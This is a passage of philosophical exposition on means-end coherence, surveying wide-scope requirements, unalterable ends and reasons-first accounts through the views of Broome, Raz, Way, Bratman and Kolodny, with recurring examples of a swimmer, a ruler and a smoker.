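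Kolodny then argues that process requirements have narrow scope. He holds that if a wide-scope requirement lets someone comply by giving up either of two attitudes, she must be able to reach each result by reasoning from within the conflict. He also holds that reasoning has to start from an attitude. The swimmer can reason from her intention to race and her belief about the entry rules to an intention to register, but she cannot reason from the mere absence of an intention to register to giving up the race.

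The swimmer could *notice* that she does not intend to register, and reason from that belief. Way grants this but points out that Kolodny's test demands more, since someone can be incoherent without noticing it. He rejects the test for another reason. Suppose the swimmer knows that she has to register. She is incoherent, but nothing is wrong with that knowledge, and it would be absurd if a requirement applied to her only if she could rationally drop it. So there may be ways of complying that a reasonable person in her position cannot take.

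This reply works well for beliefs but less well for ends, because most people can sensibly abandon a race or a test without having made a mistake in adopting that end. It also leaves the wide formula with little symmetry, since a particular person may be able to reasonably take only one of the three ways of complying. Way accepts this consequence, and does not find it implausible that someone is required to take the means if her attitudes are rational and she cannot rationally drop them.

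Way also thinks that a process requirement can have wide scope. The version that Kolodny attacks would require the swimmer either to form the intention to register *on the basis of* her end and belief, or to drop one of those attitudes *on the basis of* lacking that intention. Way proposes the simpler requirement that she form the intention or drop one of the attitudes, and leaves the proper grounds for doing so to basing principles. The simpler version also allows her to comply without reasoning from her end to the means. If she decides to register because a friend has asked her to, she has surely done what coherence requires.

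Adding times to the formula creates another difficulty, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain for the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. With times added, the means-end formula would require the swimmer either to lack the end or the belief on Monday, or to intend on Tuesday to register. By Tuesday she can no longer change her attitudes on Monday, so if she had both the end and the belief then, she can comply only by intending to register. The wide requirement has become a narrow one. Way's instruction avoids this by placing every option on Tuesday but, as Way himself remarks, it may then not differ much from a requirement to be coherent on Tuesday. Philosophers still dispute whether any requirement that spans two times can keep the symmetry of the wide formula without reducing to a requirement about a single time.

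Requirements on states may still be useful as guides. Kiesewetter has replied to Kolodny that evidence is a reason to *be* in the state of believing something, and people manage to follow their evidence. But requirements on states need something like Brunero's grace period for people who have only just learned what their ends require.

Some failures seem to lie wholly in a process. If the squeamish ruler's rival happens to be harmless, the ruler's belief is true and his attitudes end up coherent. He is still guilty of wishful thinking because of how he came to hold the belief.

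### A local requirement among others

In 2012 Brunero treated dropping the belief and dropping the end as separate problems for the wide-scope requirement. He compared the requirement of means-end coherence, in some respects, to what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, such as the duty to keep a promise. A person can keep a promise and still act wrongly by neglecting something more important. Similarly, a student who decides against all the evidence that she can pass without studying satisfies means-end coherence but violates another local requirement of rationality. Dropping the belief therefore seems worse than dropping the end, because it usually violates an additional requirement.

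One could instead remove this exit from the formula, as Way did in an earlier paper. With I(E) for intending the end, I(M) for intending the means and B for the means-end belief, the intermediate formula would be:

B → R( I(E) → I(M) )

If the ruler believes that he must commit the murder to keep power, rationality requires him to intend the murder or give up power. This matches the intuition that people should not escape the requirement by changing their beliefs to suit themselves. Brunero objects that in some cases a person who drops the belief has violated no requirement of rationality, not even a local one. The swimmer seems to be such a person. She stops believing that she must register online when her friend tells her that the club takes entries at the poolside. She never registers online or gives up the race, and she has done nothing wrong.

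Cases in which people drop an end because they don't feel like taking the means need a different explanation, since these people may not have ignored any evidence. Brunero borrows one from Bratman, who thinks that planners have both particular intentions and general ones, including "self-governing policies" about how to conduct their own deliberation. Someone who drops an end in a way that violates her own policy is at odds with another of her intentions. If Brunero's character Candice has no such policy, he is no longer inclined to think her instrumentally irrational, though she may be open to criticism on other grounds. That seems right, and it means that the symmetry objection gets some of its force from what we tacitly assume about the people in the examples.

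### Commitments that one can escape

Shpall agrees with Way that a wide-scope requirement can be true without being a complete theory, but he thinks that basing principles leave something out. In his example, Bob and Bill each believe that they ought to ask Jenny on a date. Bill has good grounds for this belief, but Bob does not, since Jenny has shown him only scorn. If both form the intention to ask her, both are rational in the same respect, because they are acting on what they believe. If both give up the belief, only Bob does anything rational. So forming the intention is always rational in some respect, but giving up the belief is not always so.

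Broome has tried to explain such differences by saying that rationality *permits* people to base an intention on a belief about what they ought to do. Shpall answers that this permits too much, because a man who believes he ought to spit on *Las Meninas* could base an intention to do so on that belief, even though rationality requires him to give the belief up.

Shpall proposes that the man is *committed* to spitting, in the way a philosopher's theory can commit her to conclusions she would rather avoid. People can escape a commitment by giving up the attitude behind it, and other considerations can outweigh it. Shpall nonetheless calls commitments "strict", by which he means that they are not optional, as ordinary reasons are. He thinks that beliefs about the necessary means to what one intends also create commitments. The ruler is thus committed to intending the murder, but rationality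 does not require him to intend it. If he also wants the support of the bishops, his two commitments conflict, which is less puzzling than a conflict between two requirements.

Shpall's account combines a wide-scope requirement with a narrow-scope commitment. It explains that dropping an end can feel like escape because doing so escapes the commitment, even though it also satisfies the requirement. The account also lets us say that someone who consistently acts on a badly supported moral theory is more rational than someone who accepts the same theory and never acts on it. It does not explain what is wrong with rationalizing, which Shpall leaves to a separate requirement.

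Shpall's critics may suspect that bootstrapping has returned in a milder form, because the ruler now acquires a commitment to murder merely by being ambitious. Shpall replies that a commitment is not a reason. But he also says that it is in some way bad to fail to honour a commitment, and he admits that "strictness" is for now a placeholder for whatever makes commitments stronger than reasons. Until someone explains what that is, it is difficult to say how the ruler's commitment differs in substance from an outweighed reason.

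Daniel Fogal went further in 2020 and proposed replacing requirements. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe his view, attitudes exert rational pressure on one another in varying degrees, and what is rational depends on where the pressure is greatest overall. The ruler's end and belief would press him towards the murder, but his other attitudes might press him harder to give up the end. Fogal thinks that every general ban on a combination of attitudes has exceptions, for example when people are not in a position to know their own attitudes. If he is right, Broome's requirement is not strict, and a ruler who does not realize how committed he is to power could be in row 2 without being irrational.

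## Ends that cannot be given up, and reasons for the means

The ruler who balks at murdering his rival can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by giving up his ambition to stay in power. Defenders of the requirement rely on this option when they deny that it commits him to murder. But if an end is *unalterable*, meaning that the person cannot give it up, the wide-scope requirement seems to lead to the same conclusion as the narrow-scope one. Patricia Greenspan raised this problem in 1975, in "Conditional Oughts and Hypothetical Imperatives", and Kieran Setiya revived it in 2007.

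### How a fixed end brings bootstrapping back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem for a ruler who can change neither his intention nor his belief about what it will take. Line by line, the argument is:

1. The ruler ought to drop his intention to stay in power, or drop his belief that he will stay in power only if he intends the murder, or intend the murder.
2. He cannot drop the intention.
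3. He cannot drop the belief.
4. So intending the murder is a necessary means to doing what line 1 says he ought to do.
5. If a person ought to do something, and a certain means is necessary for doing it, then she ought to take that means.
6. So the ruler ought to intend the murder.

Line 1 is the wide-scope formula with "ought" in place of "rationality requires". Line 5 is a transmission principle, on which someone who ought to achieve an end also ought to take the necessary means. This seems plausible in everyday cases. If the swimmer ought to have her shoulder examined and can do so only by taking the morning off, it seems that she ought to take it off.

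The argument uses what Silk, in *Why ‘Ought’ Detaches*, calls "unalterability detachment", which is much more tempting than factual detachment, an inference most philosophers reject. Suppose that if you are going to miss dinner, you ought to ring your host. While you can still catch the train, it does not follow that you ought to ring, even if you will in fact miss dinner, because perhaps you ought to hurry instead. Once the last train has left, you ought to ring. So what you ought to do can depend on the time. DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, credits Greenspan with suggesting that attaching times to statements of obligation might solve logicians' paradoxes about conditional obligations.

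In Setiya's example, as Way presents it, a man intends to smoke, is psychologically incapable of giving up that intention, and can smoke only if he buys cigarettes. By the same steps, he ought to intend to buy them, even if he ought not to smoke. Way also has a version for those who might doubt that such a compulsion is an intention at all. Someone wants the man to intend to smoke and has the technology to make sure that he does, but will use it only if the man is about to change his mind. If he never comes close to changing his mind, his intention is an ordinary one, but he still cannot give it up.

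Kant thought that everyone has one unalterable end, happiness, so on his view a counterpart of line 2 is true of everyone. But he also thought that nobody can say definitely what happiness requires. If so, people lack the belief about necessary means that the argument depends on.

Broome has proposed a counterexample to line 5. You ought to see the doctor, and you can do so only by taking the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would watch television instead of going. So you ought not to take it off, although doing so is necessary for something you ought to do. Way answers that one can restrict the principle to means that are both necessary and sufficient. Taking the day off is not sufficient for seeing the doctor, but the smoker needs only to intend to buy cigarettes to be coherent, so the restricted principle is enough for Setiya's purposes.

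One can also reject line 1 by denying that people always ought to be coherent. Since 2005 Broome has left it open whether there is any reason to do what rationality requires. Way thinks this only postpones the problem, because on the view he favours, rationality consists in responding correctly to what would be reasons if one's beliefs were true. If a person has no false beliefs and knows all the relevant facts, what rationality requires of her should then coincide with what she ought to do, so line 1 would still hold for a well-informed ruler.

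### Raz on reasons for each alternative

Few people have ends that they literally cannot give up. But Joseph Raz's argument, if it works, raises a problem even in the case of a ruler who could retire tomorrow.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees with Broome and Wallace that adopting the end of killing someone does not give a person a reason to buy poison. For Raz, reasons come from the value of things, whatever a person's ends are. He describes a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. Feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends, but she still has a reason to feed him, and therefore a reason to buy food. Raz holds generally that a person who has an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible. Someone with such a reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive there, take the train or the bus,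 or ask a friend for a lift.

Raz then turns to the wide-scope view. Suppose the ruler has a reason not to intend to stay in power without also intending the murder. He could conform to that reason either by giving up power or by intending the murder. Raz holds that people have reason to do whatever makes them conform to the reasons that apply to them. So the ruler has a reason to give up power and a reason to intend the murder, though no reason to do both. Broome and Wallace wanted to explain the ruler's fault without giving him any reason to intend the murder, and Raz concludes that they failed.

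Raz thinks the ruler has a reason to intend the murder, but not that he *ought* to. Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* (2005) illustrates the difference. If you ought to buy a gallon of milk and only one brand is available, you ought to buy that brand. If there are two brands, it follows only that you ought to buy one or the other, though on Raz's view you have a reason to buy each. A ruler who cannot retire is like a shopper with one brand to choose from, which is why Setiya can derive an ought. A ruler who can retire is like a shopper with two, and Raz derives a reason for each option.

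Raz's principle covers only reasons to do one thing or another that a person could satisfy by doing either. The woman who has promised to post a letter ought, in a trivial sense, to post it or burn it, but she has no reason to burn it. Defenders of the wide formula usually say that the demand for coherence can be satisfied in either way.

The argument also has a consequence that Raz did not intend. As Broome noticed, the derivation never uses the premise that the ruler has his end. If everyone has a reason either to take the necessary means to an end or not to have the end, and this reason divides as Raz says, then everyone has a reason to take the necessary means to every possible end. In Way's examples, you would have a reason to intend to take all your green books off the shelf, because that is necessary for putting them on the roof. You would also have a reason to intend to hire an assassin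 if that were the only way to kill the president, even though you wish the president no harm. So either there is no general reason to be coherent, or such reasons do not divide in this way.

### Killing oneself to avoid hunger

Broome denies that they do. Suppose you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could do this by eating the lunch on the table or by killing yourself. On Raz's principle you have a reason to kill yourself, but Broome thinks you plainly have none. He writes that if you had even a slight reason to stay alive, the fact that suicide would prevent hunger would not count against it "in the least degree".

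Raz replies in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* that avoiding hunger may well give you a reason to kill yourself. Having strong reasons to stay alive does not show that you have no reason to die, since reasons for and against an action usually exist independently. He asks us to suppose that your only reason to live is to water a flower this evening. The flower pleases passers-by, but it will die within two days whatever you do. Raz doubts it would still be clear that avoiding hunger gives you no reason at all to kill yourself. He also considers the objection that dead people do not count as having avoided hunger, but points out that this would not help with similar cases, such as killing one's aunt to get the bus fare home.

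Schroeder explains why people would deny that such reasons exist even if they did. We talk about reasons to decide what to do, so when someone says there is a reason to do something, we assume it is worth considering. Schroeder gives the example that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds false. The claim sounds slightly less insane when he explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. It begins to sound acceptable when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you should not even consider it.

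The example is persuasive about the car, partly because people do need iron. It is harder to believe that murder being necessary for power is, by itself, a reason to intend the murder, and Way makes a similar complaint about the green books. But Schroeder's explanation weakens Raz's objection. As the encyclopedia points out, anyone who can accept a tiny reason to kill himself before lunch can also accept a tiny reason for the ruler to intend the murder, and still believe there is a reason to be coherent.

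Schroeder thinks that Raz should accept this too. Raz explains the fault of people who neglect the means as a kind of malfunctioning, not as a failure to act on a reason. But if there is any reason to function properly, Raz's own principle implies that there is also a reason to take the means. Schroeder also suspects that having an end may always give someone some reason to take the means, even when the end is wicked. He compares this to evidence. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library with a book under his shirt, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. Learning that Tom has an identical twin weakens that reason but does not eliminate it, since learning of a third identical sibling would weaken it further. Perhaps the wickedness of an end weakens the reason for the means in the same way, almost to nothing.

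None of this helps when the agent cannot give up the end. If the ruler cannot retire, transmission gives him a strong reason to intend the murder, not just some reason. On the usual principle for necessary means, the reason for the means is at least as strong as the reason for whatever requires it. The reason to be coherent has to be strong if it is to explain why incoherence is always a fault. The reason to intend the murder would then be equally strong, and nobody could dismiss it as too weak to mention.

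### Two meanings of "or"

*In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) tries to settle the dispute between Raz and Broome without relying on intuitions about suicide. Suppose we all have a reason to speak the language of whatever country we are in. Then Rippon, who is in England, has a reason to speak French if he is in France. In logical terms, this is a reason to make it true that he either is not in France or speaks French. If that gave him a reason for each alternative, he would have a reason to stay out of France and a reason to speak French now, in England. A rule about local languages surely gives him neither reason.

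Rippon attributes the problem to the English word "or". The instructions on a ready meal may say to microwave it for four minutes or bake it for thirty. We understand them as recommending each method, though not both together. Similarly, "you can have milk or lemon in your tea" means that a guest can have milk and that she can have lemon. In such sentences "or" functions as "and", so one can infer a reason for each alternative. But in logic, "or" means only that at least one alternative is true. The wide-scope view requires this logical meaning, because the reason in question is only a reason not to have the end while refusing the means.

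More generally, a reason to do something need not be a reason for every way of doing it. Rippon may have a reason to crack a joke at dinner and no reason to crack a racist one. He may have a reason to have a drink at the party, but this gives him no reason to drink petrol.

This seems a good answer to Raz, and it also allows for ordinary reasons to take means. If Rippon has a reason to look after his teeth and can do so only by visiting the dentist, he has a reason to visit the dentist. He still has that reason if he gets scared and gives up the end, because it comes from the value of his teeth combined with the wide-scope reason. The ruler, who we can suppose has no reason to stay in power, has no such reason to intend the murder.

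But Rippon's examples include a better way of doing the thing, since there are inoffensive jokes and there is wine at the party. A ruler who cannot retire has only one way to become coherent. Rippon does say that one can have a reason to make a disjunction true without having a reason to do so in *any* particular way. This is plausible when several ways are open, but much less so when only one remains, because one would then have a reason to do something but no reason to do it in the only way one can.

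### Way on the source of the reason

Way's solution does cover unalterable ends. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for an attitude. An *object-given* reason concerns what the attitude is about, while a *state-given* reason concerns the benefits of having the attitude. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers you a million dollars merely for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin. The money is a state-given reason to intend to drink it, and the sickness the toxin would cause is an object-given reason not to.

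State-given reasons transmit from one attitude to another. If intending to drink the toxin would benefit you, and you will intend this only if you believe that you ought to drink it, then having that belief would benefit you too. Object-given reasons do not transmit in this way. Suppose Harry has good reason to give money to charity, and so to intend to give it, but is psychologically incapable of intending this unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues about it. Telling them would only irritate them, and it would not help the charity, because the chance to give comes before the chance to tell. Harry therefore has no object-given reason to intend to tell them.

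Way then argues that the reason behind the wide-scope requirement is object-given, meaning that it comes from facts about what is intended and not from the benefits of having coherent intentions. If you know that you must stand in line to ride the rollercoaster, the reason not to intend to ride without intending to stand in line is that standing in line is necessary for riding. So even if the smoker cannot stop intending to smoke, he can have a conclusive reason of this kind to intend to buy cigarettes if he intends to smoke, without having any such reason to intend to buy them. Setiya treated the demands of instrumental reason as demands on belief, because evidence does not transmit from ends to means either. Way thinks the same is true of object-given reasons in general, so there is no need to explain the demands on intention in terms of belief.

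Harry's intention to tell is a separate attitude that he needs in order to have the one he has reason to have, whereas the smoker's intention to buy cigarettes is itself one way of satisfying the requirement. Way's main examples are like Harry's, so they do not directly show that transmission fails for the smoker. But his explanation of Harry's case also applies to the smoker. There is an object-given reason to intend something only if doing it has some merit, and a person's inability to stop intending something does not make annoying colleagues or buying cigarettes a better idea.

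Way denies that the smoker has a state-given reason to intend to buy cigarettes. Harry may have a state-given reason to intend to tell his colleagues, because that intention will get money to a charity, but the smoker's intention leads to nothing that he has reason to do. This argument works only if coherence is not valuable in itself. If it were, the smoker would benefit from being coherent, and this benefit would transmit to the intention.

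### Governing oneself

Bratman (2009), in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, argues that people normally have a reason to be means-end coherent, because coherence is part of governing one's own life. A person who intends to race but refuses to register has no clear position on the race, so she is not directing what she does about it.

This gives Bratman an answer to Setiya. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that someone who can no longer revise an end can no longer govern herself in that part of her life. She then loses her reason to be coherent, so no reason is transmitted to the means. Bratman therefore rejects line 1 of the derivation for the ruler who cannot retire, and he can keep the transmission principle. He accepts that the ruler is still irrational, which implies that people can violate a requirement of rationality when they have no reason to comply with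 it.

Brunero replied in 2010 that someone who cannot revise an end can sometimes still be self-governing. Suppose a woman who does not know that her end is fixed reflects carefully on it, deliberates about the means and decides to take them. She seems to be governing herself as well as anyone does. On Bratman's account she then has a reason to be coherent, and since she cannot give up the end, that reason becomes a reason to take the means, however bad they are.

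Way illustrates the objection with a smoker who cannot give up his intention to smoke, because someone has set up a device that would stop him if he tried. The device never goes off, so if he thinks the matter over and decides to buy cigarettes, it plays no part in his decision. Bratman could insist that the smoker is not governing himself, but then whether people govern their own lives would depend on devices that never affect them. Or Bratman could accept that the smoker has a reason to intend to buy cigarettes and say that other reasons outweigh it. That is tolerable for cigarettes, but it implies that the ruler has a reason for murder whenever he is self-possessed enough and does not know that he cannot give up his end.

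### Coherence without a way out

The smoker who cannot stop intending to smoke, and who will not intend to buy cigarettes, is incoherent whether or not he can help it. So the wide formula, understood only as a ban on a combination of attitudes, applies even to people who cannot give up an end. The formula was attractive because it seemed always to leave people a decent way to comply, but some people cannot take that way. The trapped ruler cannot give up power, so he can comply only by intending the murder.

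If the ruler cannot stop intending to rule but cannot bring himself to plan a killing, he would surely do better to stay as he is than to resolve the conflict. Both Way's account and Bratman's can allow for this. Way discusses a demon who will kill you unless you intend an end and do not intend the means. He thinks that your object-given reasons still favour coherence, but that the threat outweighs them, so you ought to be incoherent. The ruler's rival is in similar danger if the ruler becomes coherent, and that danger could likewise outweigh the ruler's reason for coherence.

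Such a ruler has to be unable to give up his end, not merely reluctant. Inability can also be temporary. If he cannot drop his ambition tonight but could lose it by spending a year in a monastery, he should go to the monastery instead of planning the murder.

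## Whether there is reason to be coherent, and which way out it favours

Most people, unlike the trapped ruler, can give up their ends. On the last evening of registration the swimmer can fill in the form or give up the race, and the wide-scope requirement favours neither. Presumably she should decide by working out whether the race is worth swimming, given the entry fee, her shoulder and the clubmates who hope to see her there. If it is well worth swimming, she ought to register, and she is making a mistake by not intending to. It is less clear whether her incoherence is a second mistake or only a sign of the first.

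### One mistake or another

Kolodny, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have defended the view that incoherence is only a sign of some other mistake. On such "reasons-first" accounts, the ordinary reasons for and against beliefs and intentions already ensure that an incoherent person has gone wrong somewhere. Way, in *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility*, says that defenders of this view must show that incoherent people always go wrong in some more specific way, and make it plausible that this error is what we criticize when we criticize incoherence.

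In Kiesewetter's version, a person is structurally irrational if, whatever her situation, at least one of her attitudes must lack adequate support from her reasons. For example, nobody's evidence could adequately support believing both that the pool is open and that it is closed. So we can tell, without knowing anything about the pool, that someone who believes both has made a mistake.

If the same holds for the swimmer, she should simply correct whichever attitude is mistaken. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that the view also removes the need to ask why anyone should be coherent, since nobody needs a further reason to do what there is already reason to do.

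But does it hold for her? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs an argument that it does. Suppose it is not true that she ought to drop her means-end belief, and not true that she ought to drop her end. Then:

1. She ought to have the means-end belief.
2. She ought to intend to race.
3. People ought to intend only what they ought to do, so she ought to race.
4. Since she ought to race, and ought to believe that she will race only if she intends to register, she ought to intend to register.

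So either her belief is a mistake, or her end is, or it is a mistake that she does not intend the means.

Line 2 does not follow, because many ends are merely permissible. Suppose a shopper ought to buy a can of beans and finds two equally good cans on the shelf. He intends to take the left one, though it is not true that he ought to. He knows he will reach it only if he intends to put down his basket, but he does not intend to put it down. He is means-end incoherent, even though his belief is true and his end is permissible. He also does not have to put down the basket if he can reach the other can without doing so.

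Kolodny and Lord suggest that forming an intention can change a person's reasons. Once the shopper has settled on the left-hand can, his intention counts a little in its favour. That breaks the tie, so he ought to put down the basket. Broome and Brunero have both criticized the idea that intentions provide reasons in this way. The suggestion also seems to work only for exact ties. Someone who could reasonably become either a vet or a violinist may find that neither career is better, and that a small bonus for one would not settle the matter. A small reason from the intention would not settle it either, and a large one would bring back bootstrapping.

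Line 4 has a different problem, which Jackson and Pargetter raised in 1986. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and to do so he must accept the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. Kiesewetter replies that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write it, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. This result is awkward, though some philosophers may prefer it to telling Procrastinate to accept.

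Kiesewetter has another answer to the case of the beans, which is that people who keep intentions they will not carry out are liable to waste resources. The encyclopedia gives a longer argument in the same spirit. It concerns combinations of intentions, because one intention can affect the reasons for another. For example, it makes less sense to intend to dry the laundry in the garden if one also intends to water the garden. Applied to the swimmer, the argument runs:

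1. She does not intend to register, so she ought to believe that she does not.
2. She also ought to believe that she will race only if she intends to register, so she ought to believe that she will not race.
3. It is pointless to intend something that one ought to believe one will not do, so as things stand she has no reason to intend to race.
4. There is always some reason not to intend an end.
5. So, as long as she does not intend to register, it is better for her not to intend to race.

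This shows only that her present combination of attitudes is never the best one available. It does not show that she ought to give up the race, because registering and swimming may be best of all. Similarly, the shopper would do better to forget the left-hand can than to keep intending to take it without putting down his basket.

Line 1 is the weak point, because people can fail to notice that they never formed an intention. Brunero's swimmer does not have this excuse, because other people have told her about her condition. The argument therefore works best in the clearest cases, where it is also most convincing to call the person irrational.

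Another objection to reasons-first accounts in the encyclopedia is that people seem to satisfy *some* requirement whichever way they escape incoherence. Suppose the swimmer ought to race and register, but she loses interest in the race and forgets the entry rules. She is now coherent, although she has none of the attitudes she ought to have. One might reply that being coherent is a necessary condition of having the right attitudes, so she has done at least one thing she ought. But "either intending to register or being incoherent" is also a necessary condition of intending to register, and she could have met that condition by staying incoherent.

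The reply fails, but the objection is only as strong as the intuition it relies on, and the case of the abdicating ruler has already given us reason to doubt that intuition.

### Acting on one's own judgement

Kolodny also tries to explain why coherence seems to have authority over us if it has none. Wooram Lee's *The Real Myth of Coherence* (2022) distinguishes Kolodny's denial that there are requirements of coherence as such from his denial that people always have reason to do what rationality requires. Kolodny still accepts that rationality requires people to hold attitudes in line with their beliefs about their reasons.

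On his "transparency account", when we tell someone that rationality requires something of her, we point out what she already thinks she has conclusive reason to do. An incoherent person can usually know that she is incoherent, and that at least one of her attitudes should therefore change. So she ought to form an opinion about which one. If the swimmer concludes that the race is not worth the fee, rationality requires her to give up the race, and the requirement seems binding to her because she believes that her reasons support it. The account therefore favours the way out that she judges best, even if she is mistaken.

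This explains how the demand feels to the swimmer better than it explains why other people make it. Her coach may consider her irrational without knowing whether she thinks the race is worthwhile. The swimmer may also have no opinion about what she ought to do. Wallace's man who resolves to burn his roommate's books does not think he ought to burn them, but he would be incoherent if he knew he needed matches and did not intend to get any. Kolodny can answer that such people ought at least to form an opinion. But someone could think hard about a choice between two careers, decide that her reasons don't settle it, pick one and then refuse to take the steps it requires.

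The encyclopedia's counterexample is a woman who intends to kill her boss and believes that she will do so only if she intends to poison the office coffee. She knows that she ought to give up the murder, but instead forms the intention to poison the coffee. She has gone against both her reasons and her own judgement. Yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement, because her intentions to kill, I(E), and to poison, I(M), now fit together. It is hard to deny that she is more coherent than before, but one can doubt that there is any reason to be coherent in this way.

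### Functioning well

Raz thinks that people can be irrational without acting against any reason, so his account fits the case of the orderly murderer. His example is a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer for it, but who says, when asked when she will make one, that she never intends to. She has gone wrong whether or not the car is worth buying, and Raz's explanation is that her capacity to respond to reasons is not working properly.

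In his reply to Schroeder, Raz denies that the value of this capacity carries over to every use of it. If it did, people would have a reason to take the means. Being able to swim or play chess is valuable, but that does not give us a reason to do so whenever we can. This might be only because we choose when to do these things, so Raz adds the example of hearing, which, like rationality, is automatic. Hearing is worth having because some sounds are worth hearing, but many have no value to us. He says rationality is valuable because it is part of what makes us persons, but he sees no value in being rational about how to commit a murder.

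He also doubts that we can have reasons to exercise a capacity that works automatically. "We may have reasons to listen, but we cannot have reasons to hear," he writes. In his example, John intends to get milk because his baby needs feeding, and he knows that he must go to the shop for it. John's reason for going is that this is how he will get the milk. It would be odd for him to go in order to avoid being irrational.

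That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks coherence itself gives people a reason. If the swimmer finally registers, she will do it to get into the race, and if she gives up, it will be because of her shoulder or the fee. She need not think about coherence in either case.

Raz holds that the same standards for functioning well apply everywhere, and that none is specific to means and ends. They include being able to stop deliberating at the right time, to stick to a conclusion, and to reconsider it when there is cause. A chronic ditherer fails to take the means to his ends, but he may also fail to adopt ends that he knows he should have. So Raz's account does not favour one way out in general. Someone who drops every end at the first difficulty and someone too stubborn to drop any both function badly.

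He also denies that failing to intend the means is always irrational. One of his examples is a smoker who believes that he can quit only by going cold turkey, and who is still working up the nerve. This is less of an exception than it looks, because the usual definition of incoherence covers only people who believe that they have to intend the means *now*, and the smoker can presumably form the intention next week and still succeed.

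The encyclopedia's objection is that Raz turns a demand into a rating. A friend who tells the swimmer that she is still planning to race and has not registered is asking her to do something about it, whereas an optician who tells her that her eyesight is poor is not asking her to see better. Raz could answer that the friend is asking her to look at her reasons again. This is plausible for the swimmer but less so for the woman who wants to kill her boss, because she knows her reasons perfectly well.

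Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further than Raz and argues that we can do without instrumental rationality altogether. In Sylvan's view, much of what philosophers call reasoning about means is something else. Someone who knocks before entering your room, out of respect for your privacy, does so because knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to on this occasion, not because it is a tool for producing respect. Sylvan also separates means from preconditions. Going to the park puts one in a position to fly a kite but is not a means of flying it, and by this standard registering is not strictly a means to racing either.

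Sylvan proposes that an intention like the one to register is rational because of the value the person is acting for. That value can bear on whether to take the means or give up the end. If the swimmer wants to race for her clubmates' company, she may see that she could have it just as well by keeping time at the poolside, and then it would be reasonable to give up the race. But the proposal depends on there being such a value, and Wallace's rum buyer, who can be just as incoherent as the swimmer, may see little value in what he is pursuing.

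### A fault in belief

Philosophers are used to the idea that beliefs should be consistent, and many think that intending involves believing something. Brunero notes in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* that it is therefore natural to explain some requirements on intention by requirements on the beliefs involved. Philosophers who do so are called cognitivists, and they disagree about which belief an intention involves.

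Gilbert Harman and Setiya start from the claim that someone who intends an end believes that she will achieve it. The swimmer then believes that she will race, and also that she will race only if she intends to register. These beliefs entail that she intends to register, so she ought to believe that she does, or drop one of the two. But a person can falsely believe that she intends something. Setiya answers that such a belief would be irrational in this situation, though a false belief is not usually incoherent.

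The starting claim is also doubtful. In one of Bratman's examples, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows he goes on "autopilot" once he is on his bicycle, so he does not believe he will stop.

Wallace needs only the weaker claim that someone who intends an end believes it is possible. Suppose the swimmer knows that she does not intend to register, and believes that she cannot race without this intention. She should conclude that she cannot race. But since she intends to race, she also believes that she can, so her beliefs conflict. This account avoids the problem of the absent-minded cyclist, but it does not explain why it is irrational to intend to go to tonight's game and also intend not to go, since a person can consistently believe that each is possible.

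The weakest version, which Robert Binkley proposed in 1965, requires only that someone who intends an end does *not* believe that she will fail to achieve it. It is the most modest of the three, and it has the strangest consequence. Assume again that the swimmer knows what she does not intend. Then:

1. She believes that she does not intend to register.
2. She believes that if she does not intend to register, she will not race.
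3. Rationality requires her to believe what follows from these two beliefs, namely that she will not race, or to drop one of them.
4. If she comes to believe that she will not race, she no longer intends to race.

Up to this point she has all three ways out. She can give up the end by drawing the conclusion, drop the belief in line 2, or form the intention to register, after which she will no longer believe line 1.

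However, when people find that they have not drawn a conclusion from their beliefs, what they should do depends on the evidence for each belief. Suppose the entry rules are beyond doubt. The belief in line 1 is about the swimmer's own mind, and the argument assumes that people are reliably aware of what they do not intend, so her evidence for it could hardly be better. It would be irrational to abandon such a well-supported belief just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. She should therefore conclude that she will not race, which means giving up the end. Taking the means would never be the rational response for anyone in her condition.

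A cognitivist could reply that if the swimmer decides to register, line 1 becomes false and her evidence changes, so she is right to stop believing it. That is true, but nothing in her evidence could have led her to decide. Under the rules for revising beliefs, her missing intention is a fact to take into account, like a closed pool, although she could change it by making up her mind. This supports Brunero's view that the incoherent person makes a distinctively practical mistake. The argument from wasted effort also begins with what the swimmer knows about herself, but it only compares two combinations of attitudes and so leaves her free to register.

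Even Binkley's modest claim may be false. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who is certain he will break down under torture and is determined not to. Richard Holton uses the case to argue that this combination is possible, though perhaps irrational. Even if the cognitivists are right about intention, they still have to explain what is wrong with incoherent beliefs. Raz thinks the only thing wrong with them is that at least one is false. A person who runs into a logical paradox knows that some belief of hers must be false, but there may be no particular belief she ought to give up.

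### Coherence as a reason in itself

A reason to be coherent as such would have to apply every time someone is incoherent. A reason to have coherent habits would not be enough, since people can have a reason to be generally disposed to do something but no reason to do it on a particular occasion. Korsgaard's argument that incoherence threatens our agency faces the same difficulty. It is also unclear whether coherent habits make people respond better to their reasons, because someone can become coherent by changing her attitudes for the worse.

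A reason to be coherent would have to count against a combination of beliefs and intentions, but we support beliefs with evidence and intentions with the value of what we intend. Kolodny adds that it seems fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake.

Bratman's appeal to self-governance is one attempt to supply such a reason. Way offered another in 2012, based on the effort involved in intending an end. Someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take steps towards it, and this effort is wasted if she does not intend a necessary means. This explains what is wrong with the shopper and his beans. It equally favours taking the means and giving up the end, since either would stop the waste.

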